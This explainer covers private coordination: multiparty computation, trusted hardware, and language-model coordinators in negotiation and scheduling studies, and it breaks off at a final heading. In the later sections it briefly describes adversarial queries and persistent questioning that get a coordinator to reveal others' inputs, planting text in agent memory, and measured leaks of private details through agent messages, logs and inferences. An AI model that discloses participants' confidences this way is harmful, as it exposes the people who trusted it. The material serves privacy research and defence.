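# Coordinator agents that combine private numbers and preferences without revealing them

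## What a private coordinator is asked to do

A coordinator is a central agent that takes inputs from several people, organisations or programs and returns a joint result, such as an average salary, a meeting time or a fair price. A private coordinator does this without showing any participant's input to the others, and in stricter designs it doesn't see the inputs itself. Traditionally, the coordinator is a person everyone relies on, such as a notary or mediator. Cryptographers began replacing that person with protocols in the 1980s, and in the 2020s researchers began using large language models, programs that read and write ordinary text, in the same role.

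Suppose five colleagues earn 52, 61, 58, 75 and 104 thousand a year. They want to know their average salary, but none of them wants to tell the others what they earn. The simple solution is a trusted third party, someone all five rely on to compute correctly and keep the inputs secret. Each colleague privately gives this person their salary, and the third party adds the salaries up to 350 thousand, divides by five and announces an average of 70 thousand. Most of the difficulty is in finding such a person, or building something that does the job equally well. The rest is that the average itself can reveal something about the others' salaries.

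### The task in general form

Each of n participants holds a private input, written x₁ to xₙ. They agree in advance on a function f and want to learn f(x₁, …, xₙ) and nothing else. For the colleagues, f averages the five inputs. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) traces the problem to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. In his 1982 example, f returns a single bit that shows which of two millionaires is richer, and neither learns anything more about the other's wealth.

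An input can also be a preference:

- **Rankings.** Each participant submits an ordered list, and f returns the winner of a vote or a matching of, say, students to schools.
- **Reservation prices.** A buyer submits the highest price she would pay and a seller the lowest he would accept, and f returns whether a deal is possible and perhaps at what price.
- **Costs of time slots.** Each participant submits one number per slot for how much a meeting then would disrupt the day, and f returns the slot with the lowest total.

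People often guard preferences more closely than facts, because the other side can exploit them. Evans and colleagues describe how Danish sugar-beet farmers did not want the country's only beet processor to see their bids, which reflected their costs. Scheduling raises the same problem for language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read messages, make decisions and act for someone. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on scheduling and compared them with fixed protocols. In one protocol, every participant tells whoever called the meeting how inconvenient each slot would be, and that person picks the least inconvenient slot for the group. This produces convenient schedules but reveals a great deal. In another, participants exchange only proposals and replies about particular slots, which reveals less but takes less account of inconvenience.

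### The ideal-world standard

"Nothing else" is hard to define, so cryptographers compare a real protocol with an imaginary one. The alternative is to list everything that must not happen, such as a colleague learning another's salary, learning whether it exceeds 100, or choosing a number to submit after seeing someone else's. Evans and colleagues object that nobody could tell when such a list was complete.

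*Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) sets out the comparison in general form. In the imaginary process, which cryptographers call the ideal world, the participants communicate only with an incorruptible third party, who takes their inputs, computes f and returns the results. An adversary who controls some participants can see what they submit and receive, and can change what they submit, but can do nothing more. A real protocol is secure if, for every adversary who attacks it, some adversary in the ideal world could bring about essentially the same outcome, which makes the protocol as private as giving the inputs to the third party.

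Proofs of this kind rely on an algorithm called a simulator. It receives only the inputs and results of the participants under the adversary's control, which is all the adversary would have in the ideal world. It must use these to produce a fake record of the protocol's messages that no feasible test can tell from a real one. If it can, the adversary learned nothing from the real messages that it could not have worked out from those inputs and results.

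In the salary example, passing round a slip of paper would fail this test. The first colleague writes 52, the second adds her 61 and writes 113, and so on until the fifth reaches 350 and announces the average, 70. The answer is correct, but the second colleague has seen the 52. A simulator given only her 61 and the average could not produce that number.

A small change protects the protocol against any single curious colleague. The first colleague secretly draws a random number between 0 and 999, say 871, and adds it to her salary before writing anything down. Whenever a sum passes 999, the colleagues subtract 1,000. The slip now reads 923, 984, 42, 117 and 221 as it goes round. When it comes back, the first colleague subtracts 871, adds 1,000 because the answer is negative, and gets 350. The second colleague saw 923, but every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely whatever the first colleague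 earns, so a simulator can fake that message by drawing a number at random.

Even in the ideal world, a colleague can submit a false salary, and the discreet third party will average it in with the rest. Canetti notes that no protocol can in general stop dishonest participants from changing their inputs. The standard also does not address whether f was a sensible function to compute.

### Input privacy and output privacy

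If only the two colleagues earning 52 and 61 had taken part, the average would have been 56.5. The first could double it and subtract her own 52 to get the other's salary. No protocol could prevent this, because the discreet third party would also have announced 56.5.

Private coordination involves two kinds of privacy. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) distinguish them in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, where structured transparency means controlling who can learn what, when, and for what use. Input privacy means that nobody learns an input from the way the result is computed. Output privacy means that nobody can work out an input from the published result. In their example of a letter, the envelope keeps the postal service from reading it, but only the writer's choice of words keeps the recipient from inferring more than the writer meant to tell. For input privacy,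 Trask and colleagues point to cryptographic tools that go back to Yao's problem, and for output privacy, mainly to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed in 2006. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's input barely changes the probability of any published result.

The ideal-world standard covers only input privacy. Under Canetti's secrecy requirement, the adversary may learn only the inputs and correct results of the participants it controls, plus anything it can infer from those results. Evans and colleagues therefore list inference from the output among the problems that a deployment must solve outside the protocol.

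With five colleagues, the average reveals less, but still something. The colleague on 104 can work out that the other four earn 61.5 on average. If those four add up their salaries and subtract the sum, 246, from the total of 350, they learn that the fifth earns 104. *What Is Multiparty Computation?*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, describes the same weakness with three nurses, two of whom compare salaries and deduce the third's. It recommends splitting the computation across separately protected servers. This helps against a snooping server, but it doesn't protect the third nurse, because the other two need only the published average and their own pay slips.

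Output privacy can also exist without input privacy. A statistics office that reads every tax return but publishes only deliberately imprecise averages protects citizens' information from readers of its tables, but not from its own staff.

### Whom the participants may fear

Cryptographers sort adversaries mainly by what they are willing to do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious party may break the protocol in any way. Parties of either kind may collude by pooling what they know to learn another party's input.

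Evans and colleagues argue that the honest-but-curious model is useful, even though its adversary can seem mild, because a participant may behave well today but be unable to promise that nobody will break into the stored records later. Protocols that withstand this adversary are also often the basis for protocols that withstand a malicious one.

The colleagues have several parties to consider:

- **A curious coordinator** announces the correct average and remembers who earns 104. Trask and colleagues call the general difficulty the recursive oversight problem: an overseer brought in to prevent misuse of information becomes another well-informed party who could misuse it.
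- **A malicious coordinator** may announce 80 instead of 70, tell different colleagues different averages, or sell the list. In the slip-of-paper protocol the first colleague is in a position to do the first of these, since only she can remove the random number.
- **Curious or colluding participants** can defeat protocols that are safe against each of them alone. The second colleague passed on 984 and the fourth received 42. If they compare notes, the difference, after adding back 1,000, is 58, which is the third colleague's salary. In the ideal world the same two people would have learned only that the other three earn 214 between them.
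- **An outsider** may listen in on the messages or steal records. Someone who photographs the slip at every stage gets four of the salaries from the differences, and the remaining one from the announced average.

The number of corrupt participants matters as well as their motives. Canetti focuses on protocols in which the adversary controls fewer than half of the participants, which means at most two of the five colleagues. If half or more are malicious, the definition of security has to be weaker, because nobody can prevent them from stopping the computation early.

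A coordinator built on a language model can reveal private inputs even when whoever runs it means no harm. A malicious participant can send it requests worded so that the model repeats what others told it, which Duddu and He (2026) call adversarial queries in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Sensitive data can also escape by routes other than the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in language-model agents, list four: the queries an agent issues, the intermediate results it handles, the memory it writes and the messages it sends to other agents. Unless someone builds it to forget, an agent with a memory that lasts across sessions will retain information that an ideal third party would not.

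### The main designs

Designers have addressed these fears in roughly five ways. The table compares how each protects the privacy of inputs. The result reveals the same things about individuals under all five, provided each computes the same f and publishes only its result.

| Design | Who sees the inputs | Who or what the participants must trust | Which functions are practical |
|---|---|---|---|
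| A coordinator that reads everything | The coordinator and whoever runs it | The coordinator and its operator, for both secrecy and correctness | Any function, including judgements about free text |
| A sealed coordinator, inside protected hardware | Only the program inside the hardware | The hardware maker and the program itself | Nearly any function, including those that need a language model |
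| A coordinator that handles only encrypted values | Nobody, unless the coordinator gets hold of the decryption key | The encryption and whoever holds the key | Sums and other simple arithmetic; complex functions are slow |
| Several servers, each with a fragment of every input | No server on its own | That too few servers collude to rebuild the inputs | Sums, statistics, comparisons, auctions |
| No coordinator; the participants run a protocol among themselves | Nobody | The mathematics and, in some protocols, an honest majority | The same as for several servers, but every participant must take part in the computation |

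The sealed coordinator runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that outside software, including the operator's, cannot read or alter. Participants can check which program is running there through remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. They then have to trust the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and its signing keys instead of the operator. Duddu and He state this assumption explicitly, and they do not address side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. They also found that a sealed model can still leak inputs through its answers, so the program needs to be checked as well as the hardware.

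Cryptographic designs replace most of the trust in the coordinator with mathematical assumptions. Homomorphic encryption lets a coordinator compute on encrypted values without decrypting them, so it can add up five encrypted salaries without seeing any of them. Someone still has to decrypt the total. If a single colleague holds the key, that colleague and the coordinator can together decrypt every salary, so some schemes divide the key among the participants.

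The last two designs in the table are forms of secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let parties compute a joint result without learning anything else. Many of these protocols use secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. The trust required depends on how many pieces are needed. In *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy*, Gambs, Ranellucci and Tapp (2014) imagine a group of independent institutions, such as a court, a political party and a data protection authority, that jointly hold citizens' data. If every institution must agree before anyone can use the data, a citizen needs to trust only one of them, but any one of them can also block a legitimate use.

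In practice, the designs differ most in the last column of the table. Cryptographic protocols require f to be written out in advance as a fixed sequence of elementary operations, which is easy for an average, manageable for an auction, and close to hopeless for a question such as whether five people's written accounts of a dispute agree. A language model can answer that question, and in principle it can run under encryption, but Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take about five and a half hours.

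Shumailov, Ramage et al. (2025) make a similar distinction in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. They propose using a model in a closed environment as the trusted third party for unstructured tasks, and concede that cryptography may well be the better choice for small, structured ones. They also concede that their guarantees are weaker in kind, because confidence in a model rests on tests of its behavior, whereas a cryptographic protocol has a proof based on stated assumptions. The five colleagues want only an average, so they can use a protocol with such a proof. People who want a coordinator to read their emails and propose a fair settlement must, for now, choose between the first two rows of the table.

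## What a central coordinator gains over agents that negotiate directly

The simplest design is a language model that reads every participant's private information and proposes a result. Participants give up some secrecy, because the model and whoever runs it see everything they submit. In return, they should get something they couldn't get by negotiating directly or through their own agents.

People who negotiate directly often miss terms that both would like. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which the two sides wanted the same outcome on an issue but failed to get it in one agreement out of five. Part of the reason is that negotiators hide what they want. Suppose someone buying a web domain needs it before a product launch but hides the deadline, because the seller could hold out for more money if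 he knew. The seller would also like a quick sale but hides that to avoid seeming eager. They sign a contract that doesn't mention timing, although both would have preferred one that did. The rest of the reason is that even people who know each other's wishes have to search through many combinations of terms, and they tend to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss.

### From private interview to joint proposal

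Yang and Nyarko built a coordinator for this situation. They call it an information fiduciary, meaning a third party who may not use what people disclose against them. They tested it in January 2026 on adults whom they recruited online. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. The two bargained by text chat until one accepted the other's binding offer. For the control pairs, that deal was final. For the others, a coordinator built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then tried to improve the deal:

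1. A language-model agent interviews each participant privately for three minutes. It has the deal and the chat transcript but not the confidential instructions for either role, so beyond the chat it learns only what the participant types or pastes in.
2. To turn talk into preferences, the interviewer asks about the participant's situation and goals, then suggests possible terms and sees how the participant reacts. This produces a transcript, with no scores or weights.
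3. Another agent reads the deal and both transcripts and searches for changes that would help both sides.
4. It writes one replacement agreement, which each participant sees beside the original.
5. Each participant privately accepts or refuses. The replacement takes effect only if both accept. Otherwise the original deal stands.

Howard Raiffa, a scholar of negotiation, proposed this procedure in 1985 under the name post-settlement settlement. Its main advantage is timing. The buyer loses little by mentioning her deadline once the price is fixed, because the seller can no longer use it to push the price up. A procurement experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite suggests that people respond to such timing. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best. Bidders recommended it 42% of the time when asked before the auction, when doing so could have increased competition, and winning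 suppliers recommended it 94% of the time afterwards.

A sceptic could argue that the procedure is just a second negotiation in which both sides have a better fallback. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this view and cite theoretical work in which adding a mediator does not by itself give rational opponents a reason to share private information. Participants can also distort what they report in the hope of better terms, and the right to refuse does not prevent this.

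Earlier software had little success with the idea. In a 1997 system in which negotiators scored their preferences numerically, 14 pairs with inefficient deals reached the post-settlement stage. Six of them reopened their deal, and three improved it. In a later study of the web platform Inspire, 163 pairs had inefficient deals, of whom 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21 ended with a better deal. Yang and Nyarko blame the design of these systems, which relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, though these had sometimes changed since, and sent the pair back to bargain again. With a language model, people can describe their preferences in ordinary conversation after they negotiate, and each side then only has to accept or reject a proposed deal.

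The same approach can serve more than two people. Yang and Nyarko's closest precedent is the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that collected private opinions from group members who disagreed and drafted consensus statements. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's.

### What the pairs accepted

Both sides accepted the coordinator's proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs that Yang and Nyarko analyzed, or 87%. One side refused in nine pairs, and both refused in one. Of the 344 people who negotiated the domain sale, 319 reached a deal and rated it. People who had dealt with the coordinator rated their satisfaction with the agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 in the control group, and rated its fairness 0.71 points higher.

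The coordinator kept the price that 73 of the 75 pairs had agreed on and proposed a lower one for the other two. All 75 of its proposals included terms besides price, while only 12 pairs had written any into their own deals. Seventy proposals covered when and how to pay, and 65 covered who would carry out the transfer and pay its fees. A careful lawyer would add these clauses to almost any sale, and it is hard to tell how many of them depended on information shared in confidence. Participants did not rate the new agreements as noticeably clearer or easier to carry out than the control group rated theirs.

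The interviews also show why the second step needs care. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other subject, but only 29 of the 105 participants who expressed a view clearly wanted it. A coordinator that treated every topic of conversation as a wish would have proposed publicity for many participants who had not clearly wanted it.

Yang and Nyarko take the acceptance rate as evidence that the coordinator routinely found agreements that helped at least one side without harming the other. The rate does show that most participants thought the new deal was no worse than the old one, but they had little money at stake and had read beforehand that the system looked for "win-win improvements". The control group had no comparable conversation after its deal, so Yang and Nyarko accept that part of the gain in satisfaction may come from an interviewer's attention,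 a wish to please the experimenters, or the way the offer was presented. They also note that they used a single scenario with short online negotiations, and recorded how people felt immediately afterwards rather than what the deals were worth to them.

They did not measure whether the proposals gave confidences away. A proposal can easily do so, even if the coordinator never quotes anyone. If the new contract requires transfer within two days and the seller didn't ask for that, he can guess that the buyer is in a hurry. With the price settled, this may cost her nothing in the current sale, though it could in the next one. (A coordinator can also leak through its other messages and its memory.)

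### Who should see the exact values

Satisfaction ratings cannot show how close a deal came to the best one available. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, could measure this, because they gave language-model agents invented values and calculated the best possible result for each market. They ran ten models in three settings and told every agent to maximize its own gains:

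- In trade, two agents exchange units of two goods, and each agent starts with more of the good that the other prefers.
- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item.
- In a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same moment. A fixed rule pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid covers the asking price, and trading stops at the first pair for which it doesn't.

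Erdogan and colleagues then varied what the agents knew about each other. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, agents received a coarse hint. In trade and auctions, this was a ranking, such as which good the other agent prefers. At the highest level, agents saw everyone's exact values.

One exchange between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents shows what can go wrong when agents know each other's exact values. With no information about each other, they swapped one unit for one and got half of the possible gains. With rankings, they swapped two for two and got all of them. With exact values, the first agent gave one unit and took two, which benefited that agent but reduced the total to 75%. Erdogan and colleagues selected this example, and on average Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values. Several other models did worse, as the table shows.

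| Setting | Model | Share of possible gains with rankings | Share with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Double auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Double auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
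| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact values help agents find good trades, but they also show each agent how much it can demand. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trade from rankings alone, so they had little to gain from more detail. When both agents ran on GPT-6 Sol, exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first agent's by 22.5 in markets where the second agent had more room to take a larger share at the expense of the total. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had been missing good trades, so the extra detail helped them more than the harder bargaining hurt them.

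The auction losses came almost entirely from pricing. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the rule still paired buyers and sellers who could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. But sellers who knew what buyers could afford asked for more, most buyers offered less, and many pairs that should have traded didn't.

In bargaining, any agreed price between the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v produces the same total gain, v − c, so Erdogan and colleagues instead measured how evenly the price split that gain. They scored a price p as 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², which is 1 for an equal split, and gave a failed negotiation 0. If the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 78 scores 0.19. With six messages allowed, exact values raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100% but lowered its average score from 0.71 to 0.17, which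 corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4. Seven of the ten models did better overall with exact values under the same message limit, though.

These results suggest giving the exact values to a coordinator and keeping them from the bargainers. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four of the models on 30 of the trading markets. A third copy of the same model, told to maximize the two agents' combined gains, proposed a trade, and each agent privately accepted or refused it. When the coordinator had exact values, the combined gains came close to the maximum. With all four models, agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values.

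But when the coordinator had only rankings or no information, direct negotiation produced higher total gains. Agents who talk can ask questions and learn from each other's offers, whereas this coordinator had to base its proposal on what the experimenters supplied. Conversation can make up for much of the missing information. In a separate test of direct trade, lengthening the exchange from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with no information about each other, but by only 2.8 points when they started with exact values.

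The comparison probably overstates the coordinator's advantage somewhat. In all 30 markets, the second agent had more room to take a larger share at the expense of the total, so exact values gave direct negotiators a particular incentive to do so. The coordinator also had a different goal, prompt and way of communicating from the agents, and Erdogan and colleagues warn against attributing the result only to where the information was placed. But the markets had only two goods, so the comparison may understate what a coordinator can contribute to a complicated deal. With ten goods, finding a good exchange became the harder part of the problem, so exact values improved direct trade for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's results about the same.

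### What a short interview misses

Erdogan and colleagues gave the coordinator correct values in their experiment, but a coordinator in real use has to get them from people, who may not have thought much about what they want until asked.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) illustrates how much a short conversation can miss. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with its model Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Claude agents then traded the books for them. Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the one their agent produced from the chat. The two agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing.

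Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short interview. It also reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about the people they represented. Each of those agents represented one person, but a coordinator that starts from the same kind of interview will have the same gaps. Erdogan and colleagues' coordinator did worse than direct talk between agents even when its rankings were correct, so a coordinator that ranks four pairs in ten wrongly is unlikely to do better.

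The right to refuse protects people from the worst consequences, since nobody has to take home a book they don't want. But the coordinator doesn't learn from a refusal what the person would have liked instead. Yang and Nyarko's coordinator made one proposal and stopped. A coordinator that asked why someone had refused and then made another proposal would learn more, but the procedure would take longer and people would have to disclose more.

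### Agents that schedule meetings among themselves

Without a coordinator, each participant can send an agent to deal with the others' agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the forerunner of *Project Swap*, Claude interviewed 69 employees, and their agents then bought and sold personal belongings without human intervention. According to Erdogan and colleagues, the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Each agent in such a market has to decide for itself what to tell the others.

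*CalBench*, the scheduling test mentioned earlier, measures how well agents make that decision. Zou and colleagues gave each of five agents a private calendar with 16 time slots. A slot could be free, blocked, taken by an earlier meeting, or taken by an errand that the agent could move for a penalty. The agents then had to schedule five meetings, one after another, each involving three of them. They exchanged messages, and each participant then separately entered the meeting in its own calendar. The meeting counted as scheduled only if all three chose the same slot and the participants' calendars still matched for every earlier meeting. In half of the 90 tasks, every errand carried the same penalty, and in the other half the penalties ranged from 1 to 3. For comparison, a solver that could see all the calendars calculated the schedule with the lowest possible total penalty.

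The errands also had private descriptions, such as an intake appointment at an eating-disorder clinic. No agent needed these to schedule a meeting, and Zou and colleagues observed no agent revealing one. This is encouraging, but the agents' instructions expressly forbade sharing the descriptions with anyone outside the meeting, and the published results come from agents that were trying to cooperate.

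What an agent reveals about when its user is busy is harder to avoid and harder to measure. Zou and colleagues use a method from 2006 called Valuations of Possible States, which tracks how far an observer's beliefs move. Before any messages, the observer j gives each slot k in the target i's calendar a probability of 0.5 of being occupied. After the round, the observer has a new probability b(k) for each slot, and the leakage from i to j is

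leakage = Σₖ |b(k) − 0.5|

If an agent says that its user is busy at ten and the observer becomes 90% sure of it, that slot adds 0.4. A slot known for certain adds 0.5, so an observer who learns the whole 16-slot calendar scores 8. To find b(k), Zou and colleagues asked each agent after every round how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only changes in the right direction. The scores are best read as a lower bound, because agents may not report everything they could infer, and a separate language model that judged the messages found more leakage overall.

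The results below are for the tasks in which errands differed in cost. Excess cost is how much more disruption an agent's user suffered than under the ideal schedule, counting only meetings that took place. Unfairness is how far that excess was from the group's average.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.27 |
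| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.60 |

The two models that leaked most also scheduled the most meetings, but more privacy did not always mean lower quality. Llama 4 Maverick leaked least and had the lowest excess cost, while GPT-5.4 Mini leaked nearly as little and had by far the highest. Zou and colleagues traced the difference partly to how rarely GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints. It did so in only 6.3% of messages, against 29.2% for the other models, though it reported its availability at least as often as they did. Its teammates therefore couldn't tell when a request carried a high cost. The agents' instructions told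 them not to share their cost functions and to describe difficulty only in general terms, so GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed them more strictly.

A model's score also depends on which models it is teamed with. Each team appears to have combined the same four models with one of the other three, although an appendix describes teams made up of a single model. All seven are older than most of the models that Erdogan and colleagues tested, so the individual scores matter less than the pattern.

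Zou and colleagues ran the same tasks with fixed protocols that involve no language model. In incremental MAP, one participant, the initiator, sees everyone's costs and picks the slot. SD-MAP limits participants to proposals and replies about single slots. In DSM, the initiator offers a batch of slots for the others to score. Zou and colleagues ran DSM once with settings that favor good schedules and once with settings that favor privacy.

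| Protocol | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Messages per meeting | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental MAP | 100% | 0.32 | 2.0 | 12.40 |
| DSM, favoring good schedules | 99.1% | 0.46 | 2.8 | 23.55 |
| SD-MAP | 63.1% | 3.64 | 7.3 | 0.08 |
| DSM, favoring privacy | 48.9% | 2.08 | 4.4 | 0.00 |

These leakage scores come from the known meaning of each message, not from agents' reports, so they can't be compared with the language models' scores. Incremental MAP scheduled every meeting, which no language model did. Only Llama 4 Maverick had a lower excess cost, calculated on the meetings it did schedule.

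Incremental MAP is in effect a small coordinator. It falls short of the ideal schedule because it handles each meeting as it comes and never moves an earlier one. It is weak on privacy because the initiator, who is another participant, sees the full cost list of everyone else in the meeting. The protocols that reveal almost nothing were much worse at scheduling. SD-MAP failed to schedule 37% of the meetings, and DSM with the settings that favor privacy failed to schedule 51%.

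### The case for doing without an intermediary

An intermediary that works well tends to become powerful. If it mediates most of the sales in a market, it holds information about roughly what everyone there would pay or accept. Its operator could sell that information or use it to favor some customers, and a single break-in would expose everyone's information. Agents that negotiate directly also reveal information, but only to the parties they deal with.

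People who rely on such a service also have trouble judging it. In both the domain sale and Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiment, each side saw one proposal at a time and could only accept or refuse it. Suppose a coordinator finds changes worth $1,000 in total and gives $950 to the buyer. The seller is still $50 better off and accepts, with no way of knowing how much the buyer gained. The right to refuse protects participants against a loss, but not against a coordinator that consistently favors one side. An instruction to maximize combined gains doesn't prevent this either, because it doesn't say who should receive them.

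Legal scholars have debated whether a duty of loyalty could solve this. As Yang and Nyarko summarize it, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a for-profit company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that calling it a fiduciary may mainly help it avoid stricter regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that the law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen had confused a firm's duties with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko add that their coordinator served two people in one transaction and made no money from their information. A commercial service, however, would need a source of revenue.

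The best argument for a coordinator is that it can find deals the parties would miss. Pairs who had just negotiated a sale directly rarely thought to settle how the transfer would work, and most of them accepted a proposal that settled it. Given exact values, Erdogan and colleagues' coordinator came close to the best possible trade, while agents who saw the same values lost some of the gains in bargaining. But people may not accept the loss of control. In a study of more than 200 people that Yang and Nyarko cite, participants preferred an AI adviser that left the decisions to them, although they got better results when an agent negotiated for them.

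## How a language-model coordinator leaks what it was told

A language-model coordinator holds the participants' private values as text, alongside everything else it reads and writes. Suppose the five colleagues who want their average salary each type their figure to such a coordinator, and the fifth tells it that he earns 104 thousand. His salary can then escape in seven ways:

1. The coordinator's reply lists the salaries that went into the average.
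2. The reply gives only the average, 70, but adds that one unusually high salary pulled it up.
3. The coordinator asks a helper agent to do the sum and forwards the whole conversation, names included.
4. It sends the names and salaries to an outside tool, such as an online spreadsheet.
5. It works through the figures in its reasoning, which the software saves in a log.
6. It keeps the conversation in memory and draws on it months later, when someone else asks what people there earn.
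7. Another colleague keeps asking about the fifth's salary until the coordinator gives it away.

The first six can happen without ill will from anyone. Leaks through explanations are especially easy to overlook because people usually want explanations. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that turns down a meeting time and names the person its user is seeing then. The other side only needed to know that the time didn't work.

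### What passes between agents

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private information travels by these routes in *AgentLeak*. They assembled 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, such as booking a follow-up appointment for a patient. Each task came with a file of private details, typically 29, of which the agents needed about three. Two specialists in the field independently judged which details each task required. Any other detail that turned up in a reply, a message or the agents' memory counted as a leak there, even if the agent had paraphrased it.

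Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker agent under it, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The coordinator's replies contained an unnecessary private detail less often than the single agent's (27.2% against 43.2%). But the messages between coordinator and worker contained such a detail in 68.8% of runs, and their shared memory contained one in 46.7%.

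In 41.7% of runs, information leaked internally but not in the reply. This is a share of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an audit of replies would miss. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, such an audit would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked.

Attacks made little difference to these figures. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attack. The leaks more likely come from ordinary delegation, in which one agent hands another the full context of a task. None of the four software frameworks that El Yagoubi and colleagues examined had a built-in way to filter such messages. In a smaller test of those frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was 28% to 35%, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks.

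Each model was tested on 100 of the tasks for leaks to outside tools and logs. Agents sent unnecessary details to tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, and the logs contained such details even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 74% for tools and 85% for logs. The model sometimes reasoned about a detail and decided not to send it, but still left it in the log.

A detail that one agent passes to another inside the same system has not yet reached an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues still count it as a leak because an intruder could steal the extra copy or a log could preserve it. If the coordinator's operator also runs the helper agent, nobody new can read the fifth colleague's salary, but if another company runs it, that company can read it too.

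All five models leaked more in messages than in replies, but their rates differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of replies and 28.1% of messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% of replies and 96.2% of messages. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

The memory figure covers only what agents stored, not whether a later user could retrieve it. Lahjouji and Colaco cite attacks in which a user words a request so that the agent recalls someone else's records. An outsider can also influence what an agent does later by planting text in its memory through a normal conversation. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that reliably deletes or revokes what an agent has already written, so the fifth colleague can't rely on deletion as a remedy.

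### Harmless facts that add up

An agent can also reveal something it inferred but was never told. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for her manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge on her bank statement, a lunch in her calendar, a contact card showing that her guest recruits for a competitor, and a recent search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then mentions in the report that she may be looking for another job.

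Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks on this pattern. Each has a sensitive conclusion that the task doesn't require and that the agent can draw only by combining two to five tool results. Each of those results also contains information the task requires, so the agent must read them all to complete it.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and in 88.6% they stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, did so in 86.4%. The rate rose as the evidence was spread more widely, from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

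Four of the models also did the tasks with reasoning switched on. Leakage in the answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning texts. In 11% of cases it appeared only in the reasoning, where a log would preserve it.

These rates are weak evidence of how often such leaks happen in practice, because Qiao and colleagues designed every task so that a sensitive conclusion could be drawn. They also used one person's data at a time, whereas a coordinator gathers facts from several people and so has more to combine. Checking each participant's input for sensitive content would not help much, since each fact is harmless until it is combined with the others.

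### One questioner or four

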